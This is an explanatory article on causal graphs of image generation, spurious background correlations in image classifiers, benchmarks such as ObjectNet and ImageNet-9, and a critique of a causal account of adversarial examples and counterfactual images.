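# Causal graphs of image generation and spurious correlations in image classifiers

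## What is a spurious correlation in an image classifier, and what does a causal graph add?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers train a neural network on labelled photographs, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels, and then measure its accuracy on photographs from the same collection that they kept out of training. Anything in the pictures that correlates with the label helps the network predict it in both sets, even if it is unrelated to the label's meaning. Cows mostly stand on grass, for example, so grass helps the network predict "cow". Such a correlation, which is useful in the data but plays no part in making the label true, is a *spurious correlation*. A decision rule that uses it is a *shortcut*, which works on the training data but fails once the correlation changes.

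A *causal graph* is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from cause to effect. Researchers use these graphs to describe how a photograph and its label come about. They hope to specify exactly which correlations a classifier should ignore, and to make training images in which those correlations no longer hold.

### A cow on a beach

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an often-repeated example, in which photographs of cows were run through ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. The labels for another seaside picture included "mammal" but not "cow".

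An ordinary test would not catch a classifier that relies on the background. In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of cows and camels, 82% of the cows are on grass and 82% of the camels are on sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" ignores the animal and is right 82% of the time. It will also be right about 82% of the time on held-out photographs from the same dataset, because the proportions are the same, but it will misclassify every cow in a desert. The held-out score can't distinguish this rule from a classifier that looks at the animal and errs on 18% of pictures because they are blurry.

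*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), a review of what causal inference can offer machine learning, traces the problem to the assumption that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Theoretical guarantees of good performance on new data depend on this assumption, which fails when a familiar object appears in a setting where the training photographs seldom showed it.

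Beery and her co-authors also measured the effect using camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. Each camera has an unchanging background and its own mix of species, so the background helps predict the animal. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those locations and on pictures from nine new locations. Its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Lighting and camera type also vary by location, and the background is only part of what the classifier relied on.

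### Two meanings of "spurious"

Papers use "spurious" in two senses, often without distinguishing them. In the causal sense, a feature is spurious if it does not influence the label. For example, changing the background to sand does not change the correct label for a picture of a cow. In the other sense, a feature is spurious if its correlation with the label does not hold across settings. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), which is about text rather than images, discusses the distinction and credits it to Schwartz and Stanovsky.

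A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not the other. Water does not make an animal a fish, but nearly every photograph of a living fish has water in it, so a classifier that relies on the water will seldom make errors as a result. Conversely, annotators use a police car's livery to label it, so the livery does determine the label, even though it differs between countries.

Correlations alone don't show which features are spurious. In Eisenstein's toy example of restaurant reviews, "pizza" correlates with positive reviews because the reviewers happen to like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, so the word correlates with the sentiment without influencing it. He then builds a set of reviews with the reverse property. Negated and plain verbs ("wasn't", "was") are equally common in positive and negative reviews, and the adjectives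 are balanced too, so neither the verb nor the adjective correlates with the sentiment on its own, though changing either one flips it. Eisenstein is arguing against a proposal by Gardner and colleagues to count every correlation between a single input feature and the label as spurious. He argues that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, and that identifying one also requires knowledge of how the data arose.

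A causal graph of image generation records how factors in a scene relate to the image and its label. In these graphs, "spurious" has a causal meaning. A *causal factor*, C, is something in the scene that determines the label, such as the animal's shape. A *spurious factor*, S, affects the image without determining the label, as the ground and the lighting do. Whether relying on S is harmful is a separate question, which depends on how stable its correlation with the label is.

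### Chains, forks and colliders

Two arrows can connect three variables in only three patterns, and the patterns differ in when they let statistical dependence through.

In a *chain*, one variable causes a second, which causes a third. Rain makes grass grow, and grass turns the lower half of a photograph green, so rainfall and green in photographs are correlated. Holding the middle variable fixed blocks this dependence. If we already know whether there is grass in front of the camera, knowing the rainfall doesn't help us predict the green.

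In a *fork*, the middle variable causes both of the others. Farmers keep cows on land where grass grows, so photographs taken on farmland tend to contain both cows and grass. Cows and grass are then correlated though neither causes the other, and farmland is a *confounder*, U. The correlation disappears among photographs taken only on farmland, or only in dry country. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with storks and human birth rates across Europe, which are correlated, perhaps because economic development affects both. They also point out that, with only two variables and no further assumptions, data can't show whether storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something else causes both. All three graphs can produce exactly the same observations, so choosing between them requires other information.

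A *collider* is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. The animal and the ground both shape the photograph, so the photograph is a collider between them. Fixing a collider can make its causes dependent, whereas fixing the middle variable of a chain or fork removes the dependence that passes through it. If the animal and the ground are otherwise unrelated, knowing one gives no information about the other until something about the picture is fixed. Suppose we fix that the picture has a large brown patch in the middle. Either a brown cow or bare earth could have produced the patch, so learning that there is no cow makes bare earth more likely.

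The same rules apply to longer paths. A path between two variables is *open* if it meets two conditions. First, the analyst holds fixed none of the middle variables of its chains and forks. Second, at every collider on the path, the analyst holds fixed the collider or one of its effects. If no path between two variables is open, they are independent given the variables held fixed. If at least one is open, they are usually dependent, although influences along several paths may cancel.

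### Observing, intervening and asking what would have been

Arrows record who influences whom but not how. A *structural causal model* supplies the rest: one equation per variable, which computes it from its direct causes and a noise term N of its own. The noise terms are independent of each other and stand for everything the model leaves out. For the cows and camels,

$$U := N_U,\quad C := f_C(U, N_C),\quad S := f_S(U, N_S)$$

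$$Y := f_Y(C, N_Y),\quad X := f_X(C, S, N_X)$$

Here U is the kind of country, C the animal, S the ground, Y the label and X the image. The label depends only on the animal, while the image depends on both the animal and the ground.

Adding numbers to the model helps distinguish three similar-sounding questions. In this example, half the photographs come from farmland and half from dry country. On farmland, the animal is a cow in 90% of photographs and the ground is grass in 90%. In dry country, both figures are 10%. Within each kind of country, the animal and the ground are independent.

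*Observing* means picking out the photographs with grass in them and counting cows. Grass makes it 90% likely that the picture comes from farmland, so

$$P(C=\text{cow}\mid S=\text{grass}) = 0.9\times 0.9 + 0.1\times 0.1 = 0.82$$

This is where the 82% in the invented collection comes from. *Intervening* means that somebody rolls out turf at every site, in the desert too, and then photographs whatever animal is standing there. In the equations this replaces the line for S with S := grass, and in the graph it removes the arrow from U to S. The usual notation is do(S = grass). Turf that lies everywhere carries no information about the country, and the probability of a cow falls back to the overall rate:

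$$P(C=\text{cow}\mid do(S=\text{grass})) = 0.5$$

The whole difference between 0.82 and 0.5 travels along the fork through U.

A *counterfactual* question is about one particular photograph, such as what this picture of a cow on grass would have looked like if the ground had been sand. To answer it, we infer from the picture the values of the noise terms that produced it (pose, light, camera), replace the equation for S with S := sand, and run the other equations again with the same noise. The label is still "cow" because S is not in its equation. The new image depends on f_X, which nobody has written down for real photographs. Schölkopf and colleagues stress that a graph together with its probabilities is enough to predict interventions but not to answer counterfactuals. Different equations and noise terms can produce identical probabilities but give different answers about what would have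 happened in a single case.

The equations also suggest why the two meanings of "spurious" so often coincide. Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize that a modest change of setting usually alters only a few of the mechanisms. If the photographers go to another region, the mix of landscapes or the habits of the farmers may change, but what makes an animal a cow does not. A correlation that runs through U will then shift, while the link from C to Y stays the same. Eisenstein uses the same argument to explain why non-causal features are unlikely to be robust. The argument describes only a tendency, and the fish in its water is still an exception.

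Removing the confounder from the model lets C and S vary independently. Work on counterfactual images starts from the resulting graph.

### Two tests of background reliance

Research on spurious factors often uses the test sets ObjectNet and ImageNet-9. Both involve an intervention on the background, made in the physical scene for ObjectNet and in the finished picture for ImageNet-9. Researchers compare results on them with results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that is commonly used to train and compare classifiers.

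For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints, and one of 50 rotations of the object. This randomization is literally a do-operation, since the kind of object no longer influences where it appears. The resulting dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes and is for testing only. Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, lost 40–45% in performance on the 113 classes that the two datasets share. In a preliminary check on seven people, human accuracy was around 95%.

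The headline figure combines the effects of all three controls with every other difference between a phone snapshot taken at home and a picture someone chose to put on the web. Barbu and colleagues therefore examine each control separately, and find that accuracy differs between the best and worst settings by 15% for background, 20% for rotation and 15% for viewpoint. These gaps probably overstate the effects, because the researchers ranked the settings from best to worst within each class before averaging across classes. That ranking produces some gap even if the room has no effect on the classifier. Each class has about 160 images, or some 40 per room, and at the 29% accuracy of the classifier they used, chance alone moves each room's score by about seven points. The dataset also covers only indoor objects that a person can pick up and turn, so it excludes animals such as cows.

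ImageNet-9 isolates the effect of the background more cleanly. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from a random image of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from an image of a random class. The *background gap* is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, which can lower accuracy by themselves. Both versions have these flaws, so the subtraction largely removes their effect, whereas a comparison of Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would include it.

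In 2020 the gap was 6 to 14 points for classifiers trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for classifiers trained only on images from the nine classes. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand when trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why training on all of ImageNet helped. Training on finer classes shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly changed it. Better classifiers had smaller gaps but were also better at guessing the class from the background alone.

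An average over random backgrounds hides the bad cases. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the classifier output the background's class instead of the object's.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, include ImageNet-9 among their test sets and apply the idea of a matched pair to single pictures. They take the classifier's score for its chosen class on the original picture and subtract its score for the same class on a copy without the cue.

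### How much current systems depend on the background

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) made the most detailed recent measurement for ordinary classifiers in *How Far Is Too Far?*. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with a generative inpainting model, and recombined objects and backgrounds with varying degrees of mismatch. They measured mismatch using ten trained classifiers. Each has a weight vector for every class, and two classes count as close if their vectors point in similar directions, averaged over the ten classifiers. An object can then be placed on the background of a close class, a distant one, or one in between.

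Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, showed the same decline. Accuracy still fell with distance in every model after Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's size and placement and for the particular object and background. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

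Distances from other visual models reproduced the decline, but distances from a hierarchy of word meanings or from CLIP's text encoder gave curves of a different shape. The finding is therefore about mismatch measured by how vision models organise classes, and it may not apply to settings that a person would call odd.

With the object removed, six representative models still chose the right class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Part of this accuracy could be an artefact of inpainting. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting in 2020 because it might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues had people supervise the filling, which should limit the problem. Their models, such as ResNet-50 and CLIP, are also several years old, and their figures are not directly comparable with the background gap, which was measured on nine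 classes instead of a thousand.

They also examined the internals of one of these networks, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. In some of its errors, many individual patches indicated the right object even though the final output was wrong. A simple re-ranking based on the patches recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy, measured on the same images they had used to design it. So at least some of the time, the network has evidence of the right object, but the background outweighs it.

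Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can still have this problem even though they have seen far more varied data. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) started with 50 yes-or-no questions about objects that fit their scene, such as a bat on a baseball field, then changed the object in each question while keeping the image and the correct answer the same. The new questions asked, for instance, about a vehicle that was at the edge of the field, or a sheep in a meadow that held only a cow. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, fell from 100 to about 61. The scores of three smaller open models fell from 96 or more to about 58.

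Li and colleagues attribute the drop purely to the mismatch between object and scene, because the images are the same. But the design can't rule out other causes, because changing the object in the question also changes the object's size and visibility. The full benchmark of 2,000 questions has the same problem, because its questions about objects that are present use only those covering less than the median area in their picture. Scores on the full benchmark were still higher, at 78.61 for GPT-5 and 79.55 for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

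Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report still lower numbers in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. The best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.9% of the 124 original multiple-choice items correctly, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, whereas the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary items from the same sources. But Yang and colleagues built the set from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. They used GPT-4o to pick out those in which a misleading cue might be to blame, then had people review them. For the questions that passed review, they generated new images with and without the cue, and kept an item only if at least one of three models did 30 points worse with the cue present. A low score on such a set shows that different models are misled by the same cues, but not how often this happens in normal use.

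During filtering, the reviewers accepted 194 of the 11,225 errors, or 1.7%, as caused by a spurious cue. The true share is surely higher, since GPT-4o did the first sorting of its own mistakes, but nothing here suggests that such cues caused most of the errors. Background context is only one of six categories in the final set, and most items involve a visually dominant object (37.1%) or objects that usually appear together (33.1%). The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

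## How does one graph describe both a natural image and its counterfactual?

The usual graph treats the altered image as an effect of the natural one and adds a variable for the alteration. This graph comes from research on *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier err. Zhang, Gong and colleagues drew it in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Causality* (2021) to describe such attacks in causal terms. Qiao, Liu and colleagues adapted it in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) to images edited to explain a classifier's decision.

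### Building the graph arrow by arrow

Zhang and colleagues divide the causes of a natural image X into content, the causal factor C, and style, the spurious factor S. Content includes the build of the animal, and style covers everything else, such as dust on the lens. Both affect the image, so C → X ← S, but only content affects the label Y, so C → Y. Zhang and colleagues also assume that S is independent of C, so the graph has no arrow between the two and no common cause of both. This half of the graph is the earlier model of cows and camels without the confounder.

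The other half concerns the attack. To fool a particular network, an attacker uses the picture, the label to steer away from, and the network's parameters θ, which are the weights that training produced. All three are therefore causes of the perturbation E. The perturbed image X′ is the natural image plus E. The equations for X and Y are the same as in the model of cows and camels, and the others are

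$$C := N_C,\quad S := N_S$$

$$E := M(X, Y, \theta, N_E),\quad X' := X + E$$

Zhang and colleagues give an equation only for E, and the other equations here restate the arrows in their graph. The noise N_E covers details such as the random starting point that some attacks use. In their notation, the natural image has a tilde and the perturbed image has none. Their equation for E omits the tilde, which would make the perturbed image a cause of its own perturbation, but their list of arrows shows that they mean the natural image.

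Removing some of the causes of E gives other kinds of attack. Without θ, E is a black-box attack, made without access to the network's weights. Without X, E is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes the network misclassify almost any picture it is added to. If only X remains, E is a transformation of the image that doesn't depend on the label or the network. Such a transformation can still help test how sensitive a network is to small changes.

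### Switching the attack off and on

The mechanism M initially stands for whatever natural process perturbs images. Two interventions on E then produce the two distributions that Zhang and colleagues want to compare. The intervention do(E = 0) is *hard*, like the earlier do(S = grass), and makes X′ equal to X, so the pairs (X′, Y) follow the natural distribution. A *soft* intervention keeps the arrows into E but changes the function. If the new function picks the most damaging perturbation from a permitted set B,

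$$E_{adv} = \arg\max_{E \in B}\ \ell\big(h(X+E;\theta),\, Y\big)$$

the pairs follow the adversarial distribution. Here h is the network and ℓ is its loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the label.

In a simple example, a camera has only two pixels. The first covers the animal and is about +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The second covers the ground and is about +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier adds twice the first pixel to the second and outputs "cow" if the total is positive, so θ = (2, 1). One photograph shows a cow on grass, half hidden by a fence, with pixel values (0.4, 1.1). Its score is 1.9, so the classifier correctly outputs "cow".

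Under do(E = 0), the photograph stays as it is. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.7, subtracting 0.7 from both gives (−0.3, 0.4), which has a score of −0.2, so the classifier outputs "camel". If the photograph had shown a camel, the attacker would have added 0.7 to both pixels instead. The label and the signs of the weights together determine which way to move each pixel. With a classifier this simple, the most damaging change is the same for every cow. In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, so the attacker also needs X.

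Neither intervention affects C, S, X or Y, because E is not a cause of any of them. The animal is still a cow and the label is still "cow". Zhang and colleagues defend this by pointing out that people usually can't see adversarial perturbations. They argue that if an attack changed anything relevant to the task, it would fool people too.

### A perturbation that people can see

Qiao and colleagues study *counterfactual explanations*, which are small, meaningful changes to an input that would alter the classifier's prediction. For example, changing a few features of a face so that the classifier predicts "happy" instead of "neutral" indicates what the prediction depends on. Such changes must be visible to be useful.

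They credit their graph to Zhang and colleagues and call it "well-recognized", but they change it in several ways. A meaningful perturbation Δ takes the place of E. Its causes are the predicted label Ŷ, the image X and the parameters θ, so the prediction has replaced the true label. They also describe C as directly determining both Y and Ŷ. The lower half of the graph becomes

$$\Delta := M(\hat{Y}, X, \theta),\quad X' := X + \Delta$$

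Replacing Y with Ŷ makes sense, because an explanation is about the answer the network gave, whether or not it was right. But Qiao and colleagues' procedure also steers the image towards a chosen target label, which they don't list among the causes of Δ. This omission makes no difference with two classes, since the target can only be the other class. With 1,000 classes, there are 999 possible targets, and the choice affects the resulting image.

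A visible edit, unlike an imperceptible one, can change the label a person would give the image. If Δ turns a neutral face into a smiling one, a person would label the new picture "happy". In the graph, Y is still "neutral", because Y belongs to the original scene and Δ does not influence it. The graph has no variable for the label of X′.

The graph also has no variables for the causal and spurious factors of X′. Qiao and colleagues want Δ to change the causal factors visible in the picture and leave the spurious ones alone, but in their graph C and S are both upstream of Δ, so Δ can't change either of them. Expressing their aim in causal terms would require a second copy of the scene, with its own C′ and S′ and the same noise as the first. The single graph describes how somebody edits an existing picture, rather than a different scene that would have produced the edited picture.

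### What can an arrow from C to the prediction mean?

A trained network computes its prediction from the pixels and its weights and has no other access to the scene:

$$\hat{Y} := f_\theta(X)$$

The arrows into Ŷ should therefore come from X and θ. The animal influences the prediction through C → X → Ŷ, and the ground through S → X → Ŷ.

C cannot be the only variable with an arrow into Ŷ, because changing the ground can change the prediction. When sand replaces grass and everything else stays the same, the photograph of the half-hidden cow has pixel values (0.4, −0.9). The two-pixel classifier's score falls from 1.9 to −0.1, and its prediction becomes "camel". A direct arrow from C would also allow the network's prediction to differ between two scenes with exactly the same pixels, which is impossible for a fixed function of the pixels.

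The arrow from C to Ŷ makes more sense as a description of an ideal classifier, whose weights cancel out the influence of S, than as shorthand for C → X → Ŷ. The same shorthand would also require an arrow from S to Ŷ. Developers would like to have the ideal classifier, but it may not be the one that needs explaining. Qiao and colleagues accept that the classifier may rely on spurious factors, and they define it as a function from images to labels. Arrows from X and θ to Ŷ would fit their text better.

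With those arrows in place, the arrow from Ŷ to Δ adds no information, since X and θ already determine Ŷ. The corrected graph also lets us define S as a shortcut when intervening on it changes Ŷ but not Y.

### Three images from one photograph

Papers call at least three different things a "counterfactual image". The photograph of the cow behind the fence can illustrate all of them.

Qiao and colleagues define a counterfactual image as *a perturbed input that flips the prediction*. They want the smallest such perturbation, which depends on how they measure size. If size means the total change across both pixels, the smallest change that gives "camel" lowers the animal pixel by just over 0.95 and leaves the ground pixel unchanged. The result, roughly (−0.55, 1.1), resembles a faint camel on grass. If size means the largest change to any one pixel, the smallest change lowers both pixels by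 just over 0.63. The result, roughly (−0.23, 0.47), is a washed-out picture with no clear animal in it. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue that for real images, too, the choice of distance determines whether the change is meaningful or merely adversarial.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an adversarial example as a counterfactual, because it shows what a given picture would have been under a different perturbation mechanism. This is correct in the strict sense, since the scene and its noise stay the same, but the counterfactual changes what the attacker did rather than what was in front of the camera.

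In another sense, a counterfactual image is *the same image with one factor changed and the noise held fixed*. The fence and the light add noise of −0.6 to the animal pixel and +0.1 to the ground pixel. Setting the ground to sand and adding the same noise gives (0.4, −0.9). This flips the prediction here, but the definition doesn't require it. A classifier with weights (3, 1) would give this image a score of 0.3 and still predict "cow".

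Changing a factor is also different from changing the pixels that show it. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, object that most attacks are designed as if the attacker could alter any feature at will, regardless of how the data arose. In their example of a bank's records, changing somebody's income would also change their ratio of debt to income. Similarly, if the cow had really stood on pale sand, the sand would have reflected more light onto its belly. The equation for X would include this extra light, but an edit that only recolours the ground would not.

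Researchers also disagree about which factor has to change in a counterfactual image. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, give the example of asking how an image would look with a different background. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, use "counterfactual" for images in which the object changes instead. They take a region that people have annotated, such as a box around the object, and alter it so that the original label no longer applies. Under this definition, the counterfactual version of the cow photograph would be an empty pasture. They put images with altered non-causal features, such as a cow moved to sand, in a separate category and use them to train the classifier to ignore those features.

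*Causality-aligned Prompt Learning via Diffusion-based Counterfactual Generation* (2025) combines elements of both senses. It defines a counterfactual image by the smallest perturbation that changes the image's *label*, whereas Qiao and colleagues require a change in the *prediction*. In practice, though, the gradient of a trained predictor guides the perturbation. If that predictor relies on the ground, the method may change the ground and treat this as a change of label.

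Finally, a counterfactual image can be *a new combination of factors that is absent from the data*. Sauer and Geiger, who also use this sense, built a generator with separate networks for an object's shape, its texture and the background, each with its own class label. One of their images combines the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and a diving scene. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet allow 1,000³, or a billion, such combinations. The cow photograph might become a cow's outline filled with zebra stripes on a seabed, and the fence, the pose and the light need not stay the same.

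Their formal definition holds the noise fixed, but in their description of the finished system, each network draws new noise along with its new label. Images made that way are samples from an intervention, not counterfactual versions of particular pictures. Even with fixed noise, the starting point would be an image from the generator, not a photograph. This may not matter for training a classifier, since the aim is to break the correlation between shape and background across many images. It would matter for finding out why a classifier misclassified a particular photograph of a cow.

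### What the graph assumes

Zhang and colleagues based the graph on background knowledge. They note that algorithms for learning causal graphs from data are difficult to apply to high-dimensional data such as images, and they do not try to solve that problem. Learning a graph is easier when the variables are named attributes, although someone still has to choose the attributes. *Facial Counterfactual Generation via Causal Mask-Guided Editing* uses the Fast Causal Inference algorithm to learn a graph over facial attributes, then uses the graph to decide which regions to edit.

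*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) gives a different causal account of the same attacks, attributing them to confounding. Its example is a digit classifier that counts edges. An attacker can exploit this by tampering with small edges and faint shadows. A successful attack is compatible with both accounts, so it doesn't show which graph is right.

Even the direction of the arrow between C and Y is open to question. *Causality-aligned Prompt Learning* has the label cause the causal features (Y → C). This is reasonable if "label" means the kind of animal, which determines what the animal looks like. C → Y is reasonable if the label is what an annotator writes down after looking at the picture. Reversing the arrow leaves all the independences in the graph unchanged, so correlations alone can't show which direction is right, but it changes what an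 intervention on the label means. If the picture shows a cow, setting the label to "camel" merely mislabels it under C → Y, but changes the animal to a camel under Y → C.

The graph also assumes that every cause of the image belongs to either C or S, but some causes are hard to place. The look of a cow's hide depends partly on species and partly on breed, dirt and light, and Sauer and Geiger give texture its own category. Qiao and colleagues treat the shape of a traffic sign as spurious and its content as causal, but in many countries stop signs are octagonal so that drivers can recognise them by their shape. Whether a cause belongs in C or S depends on the task and on who defines the label, so it can't be determined from the images alone.

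The most questionable assumption is that C and S are independent. Putting everything irrelevant to the label into S does not make S independent of C, as the earlier example of cows on grass shows. Sauer and Geiger warn that assuming independent factors is problematic, because factors may be correlated in the training data and some combinations may not exist. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) instead assumes that common causes make the factors correlated. It then generates images to make the factors independent in the enlarged dataset, as if those common causes were absent.

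The part of the graph that describes the attack doesn't need this assumption, because setting E to zero returns the natural image and the adversarial mechanism works the same way whether or not cows prefer grass. But the description of the scene depends heavily on it. If C and S are independent, grass is equally common behind cows and camels, and any dependence between S and Y has to come from holding the image fixed.

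## How can a factor unrelated to the label become informative once the image is known?

Zhang and colleagues' graph implies that the background and the label, though independent overall, become correlated once the image is known. They argue that this correlation makes neural networks vulnerable to attacks, but it is much too limited to support their argument.

In the half of the graph that describes the scene, a single path connects the spurious factor to the label:

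$$S \rightarrow X \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$$

X is a collider and blocks the path, while C is the middle of a fork and doesn't. With nothing held fixed, the block at X is enough to make S and Y independent. Holding X fixed removes the block, and S and Y can then be dependent. Holding C fixed as well closes the path again, because once the animal is known, the ground has nothing to add about the label. (The attack creates another path, S → X → E ← Y, which stays closed as long as nobody fixes the perturbation E or the perturbed image X′.)

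### Explaining away

The earlier example of the brown patch, which either a brown cow or bare earth could have produced, is a case of *explaining away*. When either of two causes could account for an observation, evidence for one makes the other less likely.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient is due for a blood glucose test and eats breakfast beforehand, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading is

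$$G = 85 + 0.4\,B + 40\,D + N$$

where B is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (60 on average, with a standard deviation of 25), D is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and N is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes has a probability of 15% and is independent of breakfast.

A reading of 139 alone raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to about 57%. If the doctor then learns that the breakfast contained 100 units of carbohydrate, the probability falls below 2%, since the meal accounts for most of the excess. If the breakfast contained only 20 units, diabetes is almost certain. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, and knowing its carbohydrate content would not help the diagnosis without the reading.

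Martin and Haufe show that this can mislead people who interpret a statistical model. Shapley values, a common way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, give carbohydrate a negative score here, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes. They propose intervening on the other inputs instead of observing them. If a drip held the patient's glucose at 139, the reading would carry no information about either cause, so breakfast would stop being informative about diabetes. Similarly, a photograph opens the path between ground and animal because the scene produced it, but a picture painted from imagination carries no information about any scene.

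### A camera with one pixel

The smallest version of the image graph has two independent fair bits. Let C be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let S be 1 for sand and 0 for grass. The label is Y = C. The image is a single pixel, and a cow and sand each brighten it by one unit, so X = C + S. The four possible scenes each have probability 1/4.

| Animal (C) | Ground (S) | Pixel (X) | Label (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
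| camel (0) | grass (0) | 0 | camel |
| camel (0) | sand (1) | 1 | camel |
| cow (1) | grass (0) | 1 | cow |
| cow (1) | sand (1) | 2 | cow |

Somebody who knows only the ground is right 50% of the time, because each kind of ground has one cow and one camel. Somebody who sees only the pixel can be sure of the label when X is 0 or 2. When X is 1, which happens half the time, the scene is equally likely to be a camel on sand or a cow on grass, and any guess is right half the time. The best rule therefore scores

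$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = 75\%$$

The ground alone doesn't help identify the animal, but it settles every case that the pixel leaves open, so someone who knows both is always right. When X = 1, the animal is C = 1 − S, so sand means camel and grass means cow.

In this camera, sand is evidence against a cow, because either one would explain the brightness. If sand darkened the pixel instead, it would be evidence for a cow whenever the pixel was ambiguous. The way the camera combines the two factors determines the direction of the dependence, and where cows live has no effect on it.

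If the earlier two-pixel camera has no noise, one pixel records the animal and the other the ground, so X = (C, S). The arrows are the same and X is still a collider, but the animal can be read directly from the image, so knowing the ground adds no information about it. An open path usually brings dependence, and Martin and Haufe call a graph *faithful* if it always does. The two-pixel camera violates faithfulness. An open path allows S and Y to be dependent, but the equation for X determines whether they are.

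### How far the path can reach

The comparison of the two cameras suggests that S can help only where the image leaves C uncertain. The graph implies a bound that makes this exact:

$$I(S;Y \mid X) \le H(C \mid X)$$

The left side is the information that S adds about the label once the image is known, and the right side is the uncertainty about C that remains given the image. Both sides are half a bit for the camera with one pixel and zero for the camera with two.

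Knowing such a factor can add little for most photographs of whole objects, because people can already see what is in them. ObjectNet assigned objects to rooms at random, which roughly meets the graph's assumption that room and label are independent. People were about 95% accurate from the pictures alone, so knowing the true room could add at most about five percentage points.

Ambiguity isn't enough either. In the earlier photograph of a cow half hidden by a fence, the animal pixel was weak, but the ground pixel doesn't help if the noise in the two pixels is independent, because nothing about the ground affected the animal pixel. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the general condition for data in which the label and the nuisance, its term for the spurious factor, are independent. If each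 part of the image reflects only the label or only the nuisance, the best prediction ignores the nuisance parts. Knowing the nuisance can improve the prediction when some parts reflect both.

Under this graph, S and Y are independent overall, so a classifier that uses only the background scores at chance however long it trains. Without a confounder, the earlier rule "grass means cow" is right only half the time. However, the networks that Bersch and colleagues tested with the object removed beat chance by a wide margin. Inpainting may have contributed to that result, but a graph in which C and S are independent predicts no advantage from genuine background.

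The open path connects the label to the true S, which a network never receives. The network computes everything from X, including any internal estimate of the ground. When X = 1, a cow on grass and a camel on sand produce the same pixel, so the network's estimate of the ground is the same for both and can't separate them. Adding random noise to the estimate doesn't help. No network that receives only the pixel can exceed 75% accuracy, whatever it has learned about ground.

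### Can a network do well by fitting S?

Zhang and colleagues write that a network can do well on the training set by fitting the association between Y and S that the open path creates, "even though the genuine content information is dropped". They argue that the network will also do well on a test set where the association is similar, and that an attacker can exploit this association.

This contradicts their assumption that S is independent of C. If a network discards the content, only S and noise remain, and they predict the label no better than chance, which is 50% in the one-pixel example.

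A more charitable reading is that the network uses S together with the image. Zhang and colleagues expand the probability of the label in a way that fits this reading:

$$P(Y\mid X) = \sum_s P(s\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,s)$$

The paper attributes the difference between natural and attacked images mainly to the last factor. For X = 1, the probability of a cow is 1 if the ground is grass and 0 if it is sand, so that factor depends strongly on S. But each kind of ground has probability 1/2 given the pixel, so the sum is 1/2. Averaging over S removes the information it provides about the label. The expansion is the law of total probability and would hold equally well with the day of the week in place of the style, so it is not evidence that networks exploit S.

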